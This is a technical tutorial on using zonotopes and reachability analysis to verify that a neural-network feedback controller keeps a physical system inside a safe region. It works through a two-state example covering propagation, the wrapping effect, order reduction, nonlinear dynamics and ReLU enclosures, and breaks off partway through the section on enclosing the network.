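# Verifying with zonotopes that a learned controller stays inside a safe region

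## What is being checked, and the sets used to check it

A feedback controller reads the state of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and chooses an input that steers it. In a learned controller, a neural network chooses the input. Training sets the network's parameters but doesn't guarantee how the controller will behave. Reachability analysis, a part of control theory and formal verification, computes the set of all states that the system can enter from given starting states, under every disturbance that the model allows, and compares this set with the region in which the system has to stay. Zonotopes are a family of convex, centrally symmetric polytopes (a polytope generalizes a polygon to any number of dimensions). They suit this computation because a computer can apply linear maps to them exactly and with little computation.

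### The system and the question

Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, write the system as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)).

Here x(t), a list of n numbers, is the state at step t; u(t) is the control input; and w(t) is a disturbance that covers both external forces and errors in the model. The input is u(t) = g(x(t)), where g is a feedforward neural network. The network alternates between affine maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix of weights and add a constant vector, and activation functions, which act on each entry separately. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training ends before the check begins, so g is a fixed function.

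At each step, the disturbance can take any value in a bounded set W. These values are not assigned probabilities, so a run with the worst value at every step counts as much as any other. The reachable set at step t is the set of states the system can reach in t steps from some initial state in the allowed set X0, under some sequence of disturbances from W. The system is safe up to step N if the reachable sets at steps 0 to N all lie inside the safe region.

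Discrete steps match the hardware because network controllers usually run digitally, as *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) notes, with an input that changes only at sampling instants. The physical system keeps moving between those instants, but Xie and Alanwar (2026) state in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that their proofs cover only the discrete map. Covering the continuous motion also requires a bound on the discretisation error at every step and an enclosure of the motion within each step.

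An example small enough for hand calculation has two state variables:

x1' = x1 + x2 + 0.5u + w1

x2' = x2 + u + w2

The prime marks the value at the next step. One can read x1 as a position, x2 as a velocity and u as an acceleration that lasts one unit of time. Each of w1 and w2 lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The initial states fill the box in which x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, and the safe region is the box in which both lie between −2 and 2. The network has two ReLU neurons. It forms z = 0.5x1 + x2 and returns

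u = −ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

Only the first term is nonzero when z is positive, and only the second when z is negative, so u = −z in both cases. At the corner (1, 1), for instance, z is 1.5 and u is −1.5. This network is therefore equivalent to a linear controller, which is untypical but useful, because one can compute the exact reachable sets and compare them with those a verification method returns.

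### What simulation leaves open

Simulating the loop many times is a good way to find failures and works for almost any kind of dynamics, but it does not establish that no failures exist. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2009) explain in *Computing Reachable Sets of Hybrid Systems* that when the initial state or the disturbance ranges over an infinite set, the system has infinitely many possible runs, and any batch of simulations covers only finitely many of them.

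A fine grid does not help much. Five steps of the example depend on twelve uncertain numbers, two for the initial state and two for the disturbance at each step. Trying ten values for each number takes 10^12 runs and still leaves the values between grid points untested. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* that the number of required simulations grows exponentially with the dimension of the system.

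Simulation can prove safety in some cases, given additional facts about the loop. If the closed loop is linear, as it is here despite the network's ReLUs, the worst case in any direction occurs at a corner of the uncertain box, so the 4,096 corner runs would be enough for five steps. But the simulations don't establish that the loop is linear. If one sign in the network were changed, so that u = −ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = −|z|, checking the corners would no longer be enough. The largest input would be 0, at z = 0, while the four corners of the initial box yield only −0.5 and −1.5. Simulation can also be part of a proof if one bounds how far neighbouring runs can stray from the simulated ones. That bound, which is a statement about sets, extends the result to runs that were not simulated.

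### What an enclosure proves

Set-based methods compute with a whole set of states at once. They usually cannot compute the exact reachable set, so they compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain it. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) explains that the exact safety question is undecidable for nonlinear physical dynamics, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance of it. The paper therefore looks for an enclosure that contains no unsafe states.

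The guarantee follows by induction. Xie and Alanwar give the argument for a system without disturbances, and it carries over directly to one with them. Let F(X) be the set of all next states when the current state is anywhere in X and the disturbance is anywhere in W. The exact reachable sets then obey R(t+1) = F(R(t)). The computation starts from an enclosure E(0) that contains X0, and each step computes a set E(t+1) that contains F(E(t)). If E(t) contains R(t), then F(E(t)) contains F(R(t)), because adding states to a set cannot remove any of its successors. So E(t+1) contains R(t+1). The enclosures can be as crude as one likes, provided that each E(t+1) contains all of F(E(t)).

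E(t) contains every state the system can be in at time t, so if E(t) lies inside the safe region, all of those states do too. A passed check therefore proves that the modeled system is safe at that time. The proof does not apply to the real machine if the real disturbances exceed W or if f describes the machine incorrectly.

A failed check does not prove that the system is unsafe. Suppose the safe limit on a variable is 2, the system can reach at most 1.9, and the enclosure extends to 2.1. The check fails even though the system is safe. Trapiello and colleagues call the guarantee one-sided for this reason. The tool that Xie and Alanwar describe returns only PROVEN or UNKNOWN, never "unsafe". In their experiments, some specifications moved from UNKNOWN to PROVEN when they replaced one polynomial approximation with a tighter one, without changing the system. Much of the research on this subject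 therefore aims to make enclosures tighter.

Proving that a system is unsafe requires different evidence from proving that it is safe. One simulated run that leaves the safe region is enough. An inner approximation, which is a computed set that lies entirely within the reachable set, is also enough if any part of it is outside the safe region. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, compute both inner and outer approximations and refine them until one proves the system safe or unsafe. On two unsafe benchmark models of a space station module, with 273 and 270 state variables, their method proved the violation in 10 and 191 seconds. These are linear systems without a neural network. Even for such systems, the inner approximation is always empty when some state variable has no uncertainty,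 and in that case they recommend an ordinary search for a counterexample.

### Zonotopes and other ways to write down a set

A zonotope is the set of all points c + Gβ, where each entry of β ranges independently between −1 and 1. The vector c is the centre, and the columns of the generator matrix G are called generators.

In the plane, a zonotope centred at the origin with one generator, (1, 0), is the line segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). Adding the generator (0, 1) slides that segment up and down by 1, sweeping out a square with corners at (±1, ±1). Adding a third generator, (0.5, 0.5), slides the square along the diagonal, sweeping out a hexagon with corners at (1.5, 1.5), (1.5, −0.5), (0.5, −1.5) and their mirror images through the origin. The hexagon is a projection of a three-dimensional cube, with one edge direction of the cube for each generator.

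Sliding one set along another produces their Minkowski sum, which is the set of all sums of one point from each. A zonotope is its centre plus the Minkowski sum of one segment per generator. Its order is the number of generators divided by the dimension, so the square has order 1 and the hexagon has order 1.5. A zonotope with as many generators as dimensions, all linearly independent, is a parallelotope, which in the plane is a parallelogram. Boxes are the simplest parallelotopes. In the example, the initial set is a box with generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the disturbance set is a box with generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1).

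Any polytope, including a zonotope, also has two more familiar descriptions. The halfspace form is a list of linear inequalities, Hx ≤ h. In the plane, each inequality keeps the points on one side of a straight line. The hexagon is given by −1.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.5, −1.5 ≤ x2 ≤ 1.5 and −2 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 2, which make six inequalities, one for each edge. In higher dimensions, the flat faces that take the place of edges are called facets. The vertex form lists the corners, and the polytope is the smallest convex set containing them. The safe region in the example is most naturally written in halfspace form, as x1 ≤ 2, −x1 ≤ 2, x2 ≤ 2 and −x2 ≤ 2.

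The support function measures how far a set extends in a chosen direction. For a direction vector ℓ it is the largest value of ℓᵀx over all x in the set. Picture a straight line perpendicular to ℓ, pushed outwards until it is about to lose contact with the set. For most polytopes one has to solve a linear program (the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints) to find this value. A zonotope has a formula:

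ρ(ℓ) = ℓᵀc + |ℓᵀg1| + … + |ℓᵀgp|,

where g1 to gp are the generators. It holds because each entry of β can take whichever sign makes its own term positive, without regard to the others. For the hexagon and ℓ = (1, 1) the terms are 1, 1 and 1, so the value is 3, which the corner (1.5, 1.5) attains.

### Why zonotopes suit the task, and where they fail

Each step of a linear system applies a matrix to every point in a set of states and adds every possible disturbance. For zonotopes, both operations can be computed exactly from the centres and generators. If Z has centre c and generators G, then MZ, the set of all points Mx with x in Z, has centre Mc and generators MG. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate turns the hexagon's generators into (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.5), without any need to compute the corners. Adding the disturbances is a Minkowski sum. The Minkowski sum of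 two zonotopes is a zonotope whose centre is the sum of the two centres and whose generators are those of both sets.

Even the Minkowski sum has a drawback, because it makes the list of generators longer. In the example, the sum of the initial box and the disturbance box is a box of half-width 1.1. Two generators are enough to describe this box, but the rule for the sum gives four.

Zonotopes are also compact. A zonotope with p generators in n dimensions takes n(p + 1) numbers to store, according to the survey *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* by Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021). A box in ten dimensions needs 110 numbers as a zonotope, 220 in halfspace form with its 20 facets, and 10,240 in vertex form with its 1,024 corners. When a zonotope has many generators, its halfspace form can need far more numbers, which is also why converting it into inequalities takes a lot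 of computation.

The intersection of two zonotopes is not always a zonotope. For example, the square with corners (±1, ±1) and the diamond with centre (2, 0) and generators (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both zonotopes. They overlap in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), which is not a zonotope because it has no centre of symmetry. One remedy is the constrained zonotope, which adds linear conditions on β and can represent any bounded polytope. Its linear maps and Minkowski sums are still easy to compute, but evaluating its support function again requires a linear program.

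The survey by Althoff and colleagues compares how much computation the three operations require. The entries below show how the number of arithmetic operations grows with the dimension n, for a square matrix and for sets that n generators can describe.

| Description of the set | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | n³ | n | generally not a zonotope |
| Constrained zonotope | n³ | n | n |
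| Polytope, halfspace form | n³, if the matrix is invertible | 2^n | constant: join the two lists |
| Polytope, vertex form | n²·2^n | n·2^(2n) | faster than any polynomial |
| Ellipsoid | n³ | generally not an ellipsoid | generally not an ellipsoid |

Zonotopes are very well suited to repeated linear maps and Minkowski sums, but a neural network is not linear. For example, applying a ReLU to both coordinates of the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) folds it into an L-shape that runs from (0, 1) to the origin and on to (1, 0). This shape is not convex, so a method that works with zonotopes has to enclose it in a larger zonotope. Such enclosures can introduce most of the looseness in the analysis of a learned controller.

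### Staying in, keeping out, and for how long

A safety requirement can be that the reachable set must lie inside a safe region or that it must not touch an unsafe set. These are logically equivalent, since staying inside a region means avoiding everything outside it, but they differ computationally. Containment in the box ±2 comes down to four inequalities, while the outside of the box is a nonconvex union of four halfspaces. With an obstacle in the middle of a room, the unsafe set can be simpler to describe, because the obstacle may be a simple polytope while the free space around it is not convex.

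Practical problems often combine safe regions and unsafe sets. Wetzlinger and colleagues verified a planned manoeuvre of an autonomous car, again with a linear model. The acceleration limit defined a safe region, which they replaced with a slightly smaller polytope with 20 inequalities. They represented the road boundary as 460 convex unsafe sets and six other vehicles as 170 more that changed over time. An approximation may shrink a safe region or enlarge an unsafe set without invalidating the proof, but not the reverse.

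The other distinction concerns time. Most verification problems fix the number of steps in advance. Trapiello and colleagues, for example, ask whether the state avoids given sets at steps 0 to N − 1 and lies in a goal set at step N. A positive answer does not cover any step after N.

Safety for all time is much harder to verify in general. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every system with a ReLU controller, whether it ever reaches a given set of states. Their proof builds a network that performs one step of a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose halting problem is undecidable. The result holds even when the physical system only copies the network's output into the next state, there is no disturbance, there is a single initial state, and the network has only six hidden layers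 and three inputs. The corresponding question for one pass through a ReLU network is decidable but NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

The theorem rules out a procedure that works on every loop, but a particular loop can still be proved safe forever. One way is to find a robust invariant set, which is a set that the closed loop cannot leave once inside, whatever the disturbance. This set must contain the initial states and lie in the safe region.

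## Propagating a zonotope through the dynamics under bounded disturbances

In the running example the network returns u = −z = −0.5x1 − x2 for every state. Substituting this into the two update equations removes u and leaves

x1' = 0.75x1 + 0.5x2 + w1

x2' = −0.5x1 + w2.

The closed loop is linear, x(k+1) = Mx(k) + w(k), where M has rows (0.75, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). A zonotope method can compute the reachable sets exactly, rather than enclose them, only when the loop is linear. Methods for nonlinear systems use the same recursion and add error terms.

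### The recursion for a linear closed loop

Let R(k) be the reachable set at step k. A state belongs to R(k+1) if it equals Mx + w for some x in R(k) and some w in W. The choice of w does not depend on the choice of x, so every pair counts, and R(k+1) is the Minkowski sum (written ⊕) of M R(k) and W:

R(k+1) = M R(k) ⊕ W.

If R(k) has centre c and generator matrix G, and W has centre a and generator matrix D, then R(k+1) has centre Mc + a and generator matrix [MG D], in which the columns of D follow those of MG. Linear maps and Minkowski sums of zonotopes are again zonotopes, so if the initial set and W are zonotopes, every R(k) is one, and the recursion computes it exactly, apart from rounding. If W is not a zonotope, for example a disc, it has to be enclosed in one first, and the recursion is then exact only for the larger disturbance set.

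In the example all centres are zero, and the generators for the first two steps are as follows.

| Source of the uncertainty | R(0) | R(1) | R(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial x1 | (1, 0) | (0.75, −0.5) | (0.3125, −0.375) |
| Initial x2 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0.375, −0.25) |
| w1 in the first step | | (0.1, 0) | (0.075, −0.05) |
| w2 in the first step | | (0, 0.1) | (0.05, 0) |
| w1 in the second step | | | (0.1, 0) |
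| w2 in the second step | | | (0, 0.1) |
| Half-width in x1 | 1 | 1.35 | 0.9125 |
| Half-width in x2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.775 |

The half-width in x1 is the sum of the absolute values of the generators' first entries, which is the support function in the direction (1, 0). Both sets lie well inside the safe region of ±2. R(2) also lies inside the initial box, which matters for proofs over unlimited time.

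Each generator corresponds to one uncertain number, so the signs of the generators' entries also identify a worst run. At step 2, x1 is largest when every uncertain number whose generator has a positive first entry takes its largest value. The run therefore starts at (1, 1), and the first disturbance is (0.1, 0.1). The state moves to (1.35, −0.4), and w1 = 0.1 then gives x1 = 1.0125 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9125. This equals the bound, so no smaller bound would be correct.

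The number of generators grows by the same amount at every step. If the initial set has p generators and W has m, then R(k) has p + km. This is slow compared with the growth in the number of corners. *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs* (Le Guernic, Girard and Maler, 2006) reports that, for general polytopes stored by their corners, the set at step N − 1 can have more than (2N)^(d−1)/√d corners in d dimensions. For N = 100 and d = 5, this is over 700 million. A zonotope that starts with five generators and gains five at each step has 500 at step 99, and takes 2,505 numbers to store.

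### Boxes and the wrapping effect

A simpler method keeps only a box around the reachable set, so the description stays the same size at every step. If the current box is centred at zero and has half-widths δ, the smallest box around the next set has half-widths |M|δ + d. Here |M| is M with every entry replaced by its absolute value, and d lists the half-widths of W. The second pair of columns below shows the results of this rule for the example.

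| Step | Exact, x1 | Exact, x2 | Boxes, x1 | Boxes, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9125 | 0.775 | 1.4125 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.497 | 0.556 | 1.547 | 0.806 |
| 4 | 0.380 | 0.348 | 1.663 | 0.873 |
| 5 | 0.386 | 0.290 | 1.784 | 0.932 |
| 6 | 0.371 | 0.293 | 1.904 | 0.992 |
| 7 | 0.348 | 0.286 | 2.024 | 1.052 |

The half-widths at step 1 are still correct, but the corners of the box include states the system cannot reach. The generators of R(1) restrict x2 to between −0.6 and −0.4 when x1 = 1.35, so the system can only be that far to the right if it is already moving back. The box also contains the unreachable state (1.35, 0.6), and the next step treats it as a possible starting point. Its successors go into a second box, which adds unreachable corners of its own. This accumulation of enclosure errors from step to step is called the wrapping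 effect.

How fast the boxes grow depends on |M|. The eigenvalues of M both have absolute value 0.5, so the influence of the initial state on the system halves at each step in the long run. But the largest eigenvalue of |M| is 1, so the initial state's influence on the boxes never dies out, and the disturbance enlarges them by about 0.12 in x1 and 0.06 in x2 at every step, without limit. At step 7 the box extends beyond the safe region and the check fails, although x1 never exceeds 1.35 in any run. The growth is linear in this example, but it is exponential if the largest eigenvalue of |M| is above 1. Le Guernic and colleagues warn that the error of methods that approximate at every step can be exponential in the number of steps.

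Their remedy is to rearrange the recursion. Written out in full, it is

R(k) = M^k X0 ⊕ W ⊕ MW ⊕ … ⊕ M^(k−1)W.

The algorithm stores three sets: M^k X0, M^k W, and the running sum of the disturbance terms. At each step it multiplies only the first two by M, which adds no generators, and adds one more term to the running sum. It never multiplies an approximated set by M, so approximation errors do not compound. It can even replace each term with its bounding box before adding it. The bounding box of a sum equals the sum of the bounding boxes, so the result is the smallest box containing the true R(k). At step 7 of the example, this box has half-widths 0.348 and 0.286.

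The rearrangement also saves time. The plain recursion multiplies a growing list of generators at every step, so its running time grows with the square of the number of steps, while the rearranged version's grows in proportion to the number of steps. For 100 steps, Le Guernic and colleagues report 8.43 seconds for a system with 100 state variables, and 136 seconds and 133 megabytes for one with 200. Boxing the terms reduces the memory to 3.69 megabytes and barely changes the time. Althoff and Krogh, in *Zonotope Bundles for the Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets*, use the same arrangement on random linear systems in continuous time. One step took 0.0011 seconds in four dimensions and about 5 seconds in 1,000. With general polytopes, a step in four dimensions took 14.8 seconds.

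If only a few directions matter, there is no need to build the zonotope. The support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the support functions, and the support function of MW in direction ℓ is that of W in direction Mᵀℓ. Computing the extent of R(k) in one direction therefore takes k matrix-vector products and avoids a growing list of generators. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) uses this method for some of its Minkowski sums, but also applies a classical order reduction.

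Both shortcuts require M to be the same at every step. If M changes, a disturbance from the first step has passed through a different product of matrices at each later step, so the stored sum cannot be used. Althoff and Frehse, in *Combining Zonotopes and Support Functions for Efficient Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*, find that, for a similar reason, existing support-function algorithms do not scale once the dynamics change. The linear approximation changes at every step when the system is nonlinear, or when the verifier computes a new approximation of the network each time. These loops need the plain recursion and a way to keep the list of generators short.

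### Order reduction

Order reduction replaces a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes* (Girard, 2005) introduced the method that most others are compared with. Its only parameter is q, the largest order the user allows.

The reduction method first scores each generator g by summing the absolute values of its entries and subtracting the largest of them. A generator parallel to an axis scores zero, and a short one has a low score. The method keeps the (q − 1)n generators with the highest scores, where n is the dimension, and replaces the rest with a box. The box's half-width along each axis is the sum of the absolute values of the replaced generators' entries along that axis. The box contributes n generators, one per axis, so the new zonotope has qn generators.

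R(2) in the example has six generators and order 3. In two dimensions the score is simply the smaller of the two absolute entries, so the scores are 0.3125, 0.25, 0.05, 0, 0 and 0, in the order of the table. To reduce the order to 2, the method keeps (0.3125, −0.375) and (0.375, −0.25). The remaining four fit in a box with half-widths 0.075 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.225 and 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. The reduced zonotope has the generators

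(0.3125, −0.375), (0.375, −0.25), (0.225, 0), (0, 0.15).

Its half-widths are still 0.9125 and 0.775. The method never adds error along the axes, as Althoff and Frehse point out. For k generators it takes on the order of nk log k operations, far fewer than the multiplication by M. The added error lies in oblique directions. Along (1, 1) the support function rises from 0.4625 to 0.5625, and the area of the set grows from 1.07 to 1.36. One step later, part of this error lies along the x1 axis, where the half-width is 0.547 instead of 0.497.

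Limiting the number of generators brings back the wrapping effect, but in a much weaker form, because the largest generators keep their directions. With a limit of four generators at every step, the example's half-widths at step 7 are 0.375 and 0.303. The exact values are 0.348 and 0.286, and plain boxes give 2.024 and 1.052. The limit loses a little precision but keeps the amount of computation per step constant, however long the run.

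Girard's reduction can noticeably enlarge the zonotope. In *Comparison of Reachability Methods for Uncertain Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, Ben Makhlouf, Hänsch and Kowalewski computed ten steps of a two-dimensional system with and without the reduction. The reduced zonotope, with 10 generators, was visibly larger than the unreduced one, with 20. The right limit on the number of generators depends on the system and the margin to the safe region. In practice, one raises the limit until the check passes or the computation takes too long.

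Several later methods use a better container than a box. One family picks n directions, changes coordinates so that these directions become the axes, encloses the set in a box, and transforms the box back into a parallelotope. The methods differ in how they pick the directions. An exhaustive search tries combinations of the zonotope's generators and keeps the parallelotope with the smallest volume. Principal component analysis takes perpendicular directions along which the generators vary most. A third approach treats the n new generators as unknowns and minimises the volume numerically, while requiring the parallelotope to contain the old zonotope.

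Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff compared these methods in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, using 100 random zonotopes for each combination of dimension and order. They reduced each zonotope to order 1, a parallelotope, which shows the differences most clearly. They measured looseness as the n-th root of the ratio of the new volume to the old, so 1 would be perfect.

| Method | 3 dimensions, 6 generators | Time | 6 dimensions, 36 generators | Time |
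|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.647 | under 0.0005 s | 1.666 | under 0.0005 s |
| Principal components | 1.374 | under 0.0005 s | 1.586 | 0.001 s |
| Exhaustive search | 1.099 | 0.007 s | 1.446 | 556 s |
| Direct optimisation | 1.122 | 0.504 s | 1.389 | 3.4 s |

Because these ratios are sixth roots of volume ratios in six dimensions, they understate the excess volume. A ratio of 1.666 corresponds to a volume 21 times too large, and even 1.389 to one 7 times too large. The exhaustive search gives excellent results but is only practical for small problems. From about 20 dimensions, only the box and principal component methods ran in acceptable time. Principal components gained little there, with a ratio relative to the box method of 0.925 in 45 dimensions at order 10, and 0.976 at order 30. Kopetzki and colleagues also tested a clustering method that usually did well in three dimensions but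 had a ratio of nearly 22 in one six-dimensional case.

These figures overstate what a verification run loses. A run normally reduces to an order well above 1, so only the least important generators go into the parallelotope. Random directions are also a poor model of a control loop, where old disturbance generators are powers of M applied to the same few vectors and often line up. In R(2), for example, the generator (0.075, −0.05) is 0.2 times (0.375, −0.25), and (0.05, 0) is parallel to (0.1, 0). Adding parallel generators together reduces the six to four with no error, whereas Girard's method, which scores each generator separately, increased the area by 27 per cent to reach the same number.

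*RAZeR* (2026) builds on a general form of this idea, called absorption. It writes a surplus generator as a combination of n retained ones, g = v1g1 + … + vngn, and lengthens each retained generator gi by the factor 1 + |vi|. The enlarged set contains the old one because the added length lets the retained generators produce every multiple of g between −g and g. If g is parallel to one of them, absorbing it adds no error. The method absorbs generators where this helps and encloses the rest in a box. It also considers the next matrix M when it chooses, because the reduction error matters only after M has been applied. A poor guess about M makes the result looser, but it remains sound. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), which is meant for monitors that run alongside a system, looks further ahead and takes later reductions into account when it selects a reduction method at each step.

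*Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) formulates reduction as an optimisation problem that minimises an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance between the original and reduced zonotopes, which is the greatest distance from a point of either set to the nearest point of the other. The Hausdorff distance is a more natural measure than volume for checking whether the set crosses a boundary, since a long thin spike has little volume but can still leave the safe region. However, minimising the bound requires an iterative optimisation at every reduction, whereas Girard's method requires a sort. Reduction is also useful before converting a zonotope into inequalities, where the number of generators matters far more.

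### Nonlinear dynamics

Most physical systems are not linear, and a zonotope mapped through a nonlinear function f is generally not a zonotope. The usual approach replaces f by a linear function near the centre of the current set and adds a bound on the difference. For each component of f, Taylor's theorem gives

fi(x) = fi(c) + Ji(x − c) + ½(x − c)ᵀHi(ξ)(x − c),

where c is the centre, Ji is the row of first derivatives at c, Hi is the matrix of second derivatives, and ξ is some unknown point between c and x. The last term is the remainder. This is an equation and involves no approximation, so a bound on the remainder that holds for every possible ξ makes the whole step sound.

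Such a bound can be found by enclosing R(k) in a box with half-widths δ and computing the largest absolute value of each second derivative over that box. If H̄i is the matrix of these values for component i, the remainder in that component is at most ri = ½ δᵀH̄iδ. The centre of the next enclosure is f(c) plus the centre of W. Its generators are those of R(k) multiplied by the matrix J of first derivatives, those of W, and n more for the box with half-widths r1 to rn. Althoff and Krogh describe this as treating the linearisation error as an additional uncertain input. If the disturbance is not additive, the expansion must also include w. A nonlinear network contributes its own error set, which is added in the same way.

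In discrete time, R(k) is known before one computes the bound, so the procedure isn't circular. But the remainder scales at least with the square of the set's width, while the linear part of the step scales with the width. A wide set therefore has a large remainder, which makes the next set wider and the next remainder larger.

The enclosure can diverge even when the system converges, as happens with the one-variable system x' = 0.5x − 0.5x³, without disturbance and with initial states between −r and r. At the centre, 0, the linear part is 0.5x and the remainder −0.5x³ is at most 0.5r³ in absolute value, so the enclosure has half-width 0.5r + 0.5r³ after one step. From r = 0.8 the half-widths are 0.656, 0.469 and so on towards zero. From r = 1.2 they are 1.464, 2.301, 7.241, and they keep growing. Yet from any state between −1.2 and 1.2, the next state of the system is at most 0.264 from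 zero, and later states are closer still. At x = 1.2 the linear part is 0.6 and the remainder is −0.864, so they largely cancel, but the enclosure adds the remainder with both signs and loses the cancellation. The general formula with second derivatives gives an even looser remainder bound, 1.5r³.

Splitting the set tightens the bound. If we cut the interval from −1.2 to 1.2 at zero and linearise the right half about its centre, 0.6, the derivative there is −0.04 and the remainder lies between −0.432 and 0. The next state then lies between −0.264 and 0.216. The left half gives the mirror image, so a single cut reduces the half-width after one step from 1.464 to 0.264, which is the exact value.

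Splitting the set takes much more computation in higher dimensions, because one cut in each of n directions makes 2^n pieces, and later steps may have to cut each piece again. Zonotopes are also harder to split, because half of a zonotope is generally not a zonotope. Althoff and Krogh note that one has to enclose the set in a parallelotope first and then halve one of its generators, so each cut begins by enlarging the set. They propose storing an intersection of zonotopes as a list, without computing the intersection, so that a cut adds one more zonotope to the list and introduces no error. This representation completed the verification of an evasive manoeuvre by a car with nonlinear dynamics, while single zonotopes and general polytopes failed.

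Zonotopes propagated through local linear models can't prove that a nonlinear system is safe if the recursion leaves out the remainder term. *ZonoReach* (El-Hajj, van Beers and Solanki, 2025) leaves it out for nonlinear systems that include an inverted pendulum. The omission is acceptable there because the zonotopes are used to choose intermediate targets for a controller. A slightly wrong set leads at worst to a poorer target, and the controller plans again a few steps later.

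### Uncertain models and the time between samples

The matrix M depends on masses, lengths and friction coefficients that are not known exactly. If each entry of M can differ from its nominal value by up to the corresponding entry of a matrix E, then Mx can be off by at most E|x|. Adding a box with half-widths E|x| at each step covers this error, with |x| taken at its largest over the current set. If every entry of M in the example is uncertain by 0.02, the box has half-width 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 in both directions, and R(1) grows from 1.35 × 0.6 to 1.39 × 0.64. The error is proportional to the size of the set, so it grows more slowly with the set than a linearisation remainder does, but it can still turn a shrinking enclosure into a growing one.

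Methods for continuous-time systems describe the possible matrices more carefully. Althoff, Krogh and Stursberg, in *Analyzing Reachability of Linear Dynamic Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, use either intervals for the entries or matrix zonotopes, which are a central matrix plus a bounded combination of generator matrices. A matrix zonotope can represent one unknown mass affecting several entries at once, which separate intervals cannot. Using intervals, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss handle systems with up to 100 dimensions within a few seconds in *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs*.

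All the sets so far describe the state only at the sampling instants, so a violation between samples can go undetected. In the example, the run from (1, 1) without disturbance starts with position 1, velocity 1 and acceleration −1.5, so its position at time s is 1 + s − 0.75s². The position is 1 at the first sample and 1.25 at the next, but it peaks at 1.333 in between, at s = 2/3. Without disturbances, every run would satisfy a safety limit of 1.3 at every sample, but this run would exceed the limit between samples.

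Althoff and colleagues, in their work on hybrid systems, cover the motion during the interval by taking the convex hull of the sets at its start and end, then enlarging the hull until it contains all the curved paths and the effect of the inputs. For a linear system dx/dt = Ax, Ben Makhlouf and colleagues enlarge the hull by a ball of radius (e^(r‖A‖) − 1 − r‖A‖) times the largest size of a state in the set, where r is the length of the interval and ‖A‖ is the norm of A. For short intervals this radius shrinks with the square of r, so halving the sampling time reduces it to about a quarter. In the example, the hull reaches only 1.25 in the x1 direction, so the enlargement must add at least the missing 0.083.

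## Enclosing what the neural network does

The sets in the previous section were exact because algebra showed that the example's network returns −z for every state. A network with hundreds of neurons can't be simplified this way, so a verifier passes the current zonotope through the network one layer at a time and encloses the effect of each activation function. The verifier then combines the resulting set of control inputs with the dynamics.

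### One layer, step by step

A layer's affine map, with weight matrix W and constant vector b, maps a zonotope with centre c and generators G exactly to one with centre Wc + b and generators WG. In the example, the first layer maps the initial box to values of z with generators 0.5 (from x1) and 1 (from x2), so z lies between −1.5 and 1.5.

Next, the method bounds the number that enters each ReLU. The lower bound L is the neuron's centre minus the sum of the absolute values of its generator entries, and the upper bound U (distinct from the control input u) is the centre plus that sum. If L ≥ 0, the ReLU returns its input, so the neuron's centre and generator entries don't change. If U ≤ 0, it returns zero, so they all become zero. Both cases are exact, so only a neuron whose range crosses zero, called unstable in the literature, needs an approximation.

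For an unstable neuron, the method replaces ReLU(z) with a linear function λz plus a bounded error, and it has to choose the slope λ between 0 and 1. The error is ReLU(z) − λz. For negative z it equals −λz, which falls from −λL at the left end of the range to 0. For positive z it equals (1 − λ)z, which rises from 0 to (1 − λ)U. The error therefore lies between 0 and the larger of −λL and (1 − λ)U. A steeper slope increases the first number and reduces the second, so the error range is smallest when they are equal. This gives

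λ = U/(U − L), μ = −UL/(2(U − L)),

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + με, with ε between −1 and 1.

Here μ is half the largest error. The method multiplies the neuron's centre and generator entries by λ, adds μ to the centre, and appends one new generator whose only nonzero entry is μ, in that neuron's coordinate. A layer with 100 unstable neurons therefore adds 100 generators.

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* lists this relaxation together with its counterpart for the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, two smooth S-shaped activations. For these, the line's slope λ is the smaller of the function's derivatives at L and U. The function is at least as steep as the line between L and U, so the function minus the line never decreases and is smallest at L and largest at U.

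The error μ grows as the range from L to U widens. For example, a range from −r to r gives μ = r/4. Errors in one layer also widen the ranges in the next, which makes more neurons unstable and their errors larger.

### Why the control must keep its dependence on the state

In the example both ReLUs have the range −1.5 to 1.5, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.375:

ReLU(z) = 0.5z + 0.375 + 0.375ε1

ReLU(−z) = −0.5z + 0.375 + 0.375ε2

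u = −ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = −z − 0.375ε1 + 0.375ε2.

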